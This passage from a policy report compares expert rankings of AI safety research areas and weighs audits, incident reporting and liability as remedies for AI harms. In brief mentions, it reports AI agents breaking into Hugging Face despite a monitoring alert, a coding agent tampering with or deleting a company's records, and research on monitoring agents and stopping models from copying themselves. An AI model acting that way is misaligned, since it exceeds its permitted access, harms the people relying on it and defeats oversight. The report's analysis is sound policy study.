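The Delphi study can't fill in the missing row of the table for real harms, because Saeri and colleagues asked how severe each risk is, but not which measures would work or how easy each risk is to reduce. They point out that a moderate risk may be very easy to fix, while a catastrophic one that nobody knows how to reduce may call for restricting deployment or halting development.

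### A survey of research priorities

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, did ask about both importance and the value of extra money, though for areas of technical research rather than for harms. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one of 105 areas. Each rater said how far they agreed with two statements about an area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Importance:** solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
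- **Tractability:** about $10 million more over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying their two average scores, so the highest possible result was 25. They left out 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question and ranked the other 76. The table shows some of the results, with the number of raters in brackets.

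| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1 |
| Testing models for dangerous knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 4 |
| Controlling access to a model's internal values | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 | 44 |
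| Stopping models from leaking or copying themselves | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 11.00 | 58 |

Access control scored slightly higher than agent monitoring for importance but ranked 40 places lower, because the raters doubted that $10 million would achieve much there. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger and longer programmes for such areas. A government with $500 million to spend might therefore rank the areas differently from a small foundation.

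Small changes in the ratings could also alter the order. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If one of them had given it 3, its product would have been about 18.4 and it would have fallen to sixth place. The result for agent monitoring is more reliable because nine people rated it and largely agreed. The survey closed in March 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the raters' concern looks well judged. But better monitoring doesn't guarantee less harm, since OpenAI's staff let their test continue after a monitoring tool had raised an alert.

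The product also doesn't estimate how much harm an area of research would prevent. Raters scored their agreement with a statement, so a 4 doesn't mean that an area would prevent twice as much harm as a 2. The scores don't count harm that the research itself might do. One respondent worried that work on predicting new abilities could help developers build more dangerous systems.

The survey can't rank familiar harms against emerging ones because all 20 areas under fairness, privacy, accountability and ethics were among the 29 with too few ratings. Of the respondents who described their background, 84 per cent worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that the survey may underrepresent views on privacy and fairness. Very few respondents rated bias research, but a reader who sees only the published ranking could easily assume that experts had rated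 it a poor investment.

### Remedies for both kinds of harm

In an early version of their paper, Bengio and colleagues argued that no one has to choose between addressing present and emerging risks, because the two often have similar causes and solutions. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that a safeguard developers build into a model could reduce several risks at once, because the same model can help people launch cyberattacks, spread disinformation and design weapons. But they add that such safeguards can't fix problems caused by the structure of markets, such as the concentration of power in a few companies.

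Independent audits, incident reporting and legal liability might help with all five harms. The table gives a rough judgement of how each would work.

| Harm | Independent audits | Incident reporting | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Useful, by comparing results across groups | Weak, because victims seldom know | Possible, but causes are hard to trace |
| Loss of privacy | Useful for leaks of training data | Useful for leaks, weak for inference | Useful when a company can identify the people exposed |
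| Fraud | Limited, because criminals choose how to use a model | Useful for spotting new methods | More useful against banks than against distant criminals |
| Overreliance | Useful only if auditors test users as well | Weak for gradual harm | Uncertain while the courts consider the first cases |
| Unintended goal pursuit | Useful, with tests of agents on hard or impossible tasks | Useful if it includes near misses | Useful for small accidents, weak for catastrophes |

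Audits for familiar and emerging harms mainly share a need for legal access. A law could give independent auditors the right to examine AI systems, whatever they are looking for. But an auditor who checks a hiring tool for racial bias learns nothing about whether a coding agent tampers with its records, so the two audits need different tests and probably different people. Better measurement methods could help both. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, research on how to evaluate AI systems ranked 14th and received more ratings than almost any other area. Cost also matters. One Delphi panellist noted that a bias-detection tool has no effect if the developers who need it can't afford it.

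Like the incident databases, incident reporting works only for harms that people notice, whether old or new. For severe future harms, near misses matter most. A reporting rule that covered only injuries and financial losses would have missed the warning signs at OpenAI in the weeks before the break-in.

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent harm. Saeri and colleagues list liability with regulation, mandatory insurance and transparency rules as ways to make developers bear costs that now fall on the public. One panellist doubted that liability would work for discrimination, because nobody can trace a particular unfair result to a particular choice in training. The same panellist thought users should bear more responsibility than developers, comparing users to a person who commits a crime with a knife and developers to the knife's maker.

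With a catastrophe, the difficulty is that no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage:

- Expected damage: 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion
- Most the company can expect to pay: 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

Liability would make the company consider only a twentieth of the harm it risks. One panellist described the extreme case, in which AI causes human extinction and nobody is left to hold the developer liable. Compulsory insurance would help a little, since insurers might demand safety checks before any damage occurred, but insurers have limited funds too. Another panellist suggested that developers jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another and set minimum standards.

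Some good remedies help with only one kind of harm. Delaying unusual bank transfers can stop scams, for example, but it doesn't help a rejected job applicant, a patient whose doctor trusted a wrong diagnosis or a company whose coding agent deleted its records. A government that paid only for remedies that work against several kinds of harm would miss cheap protections like this one.
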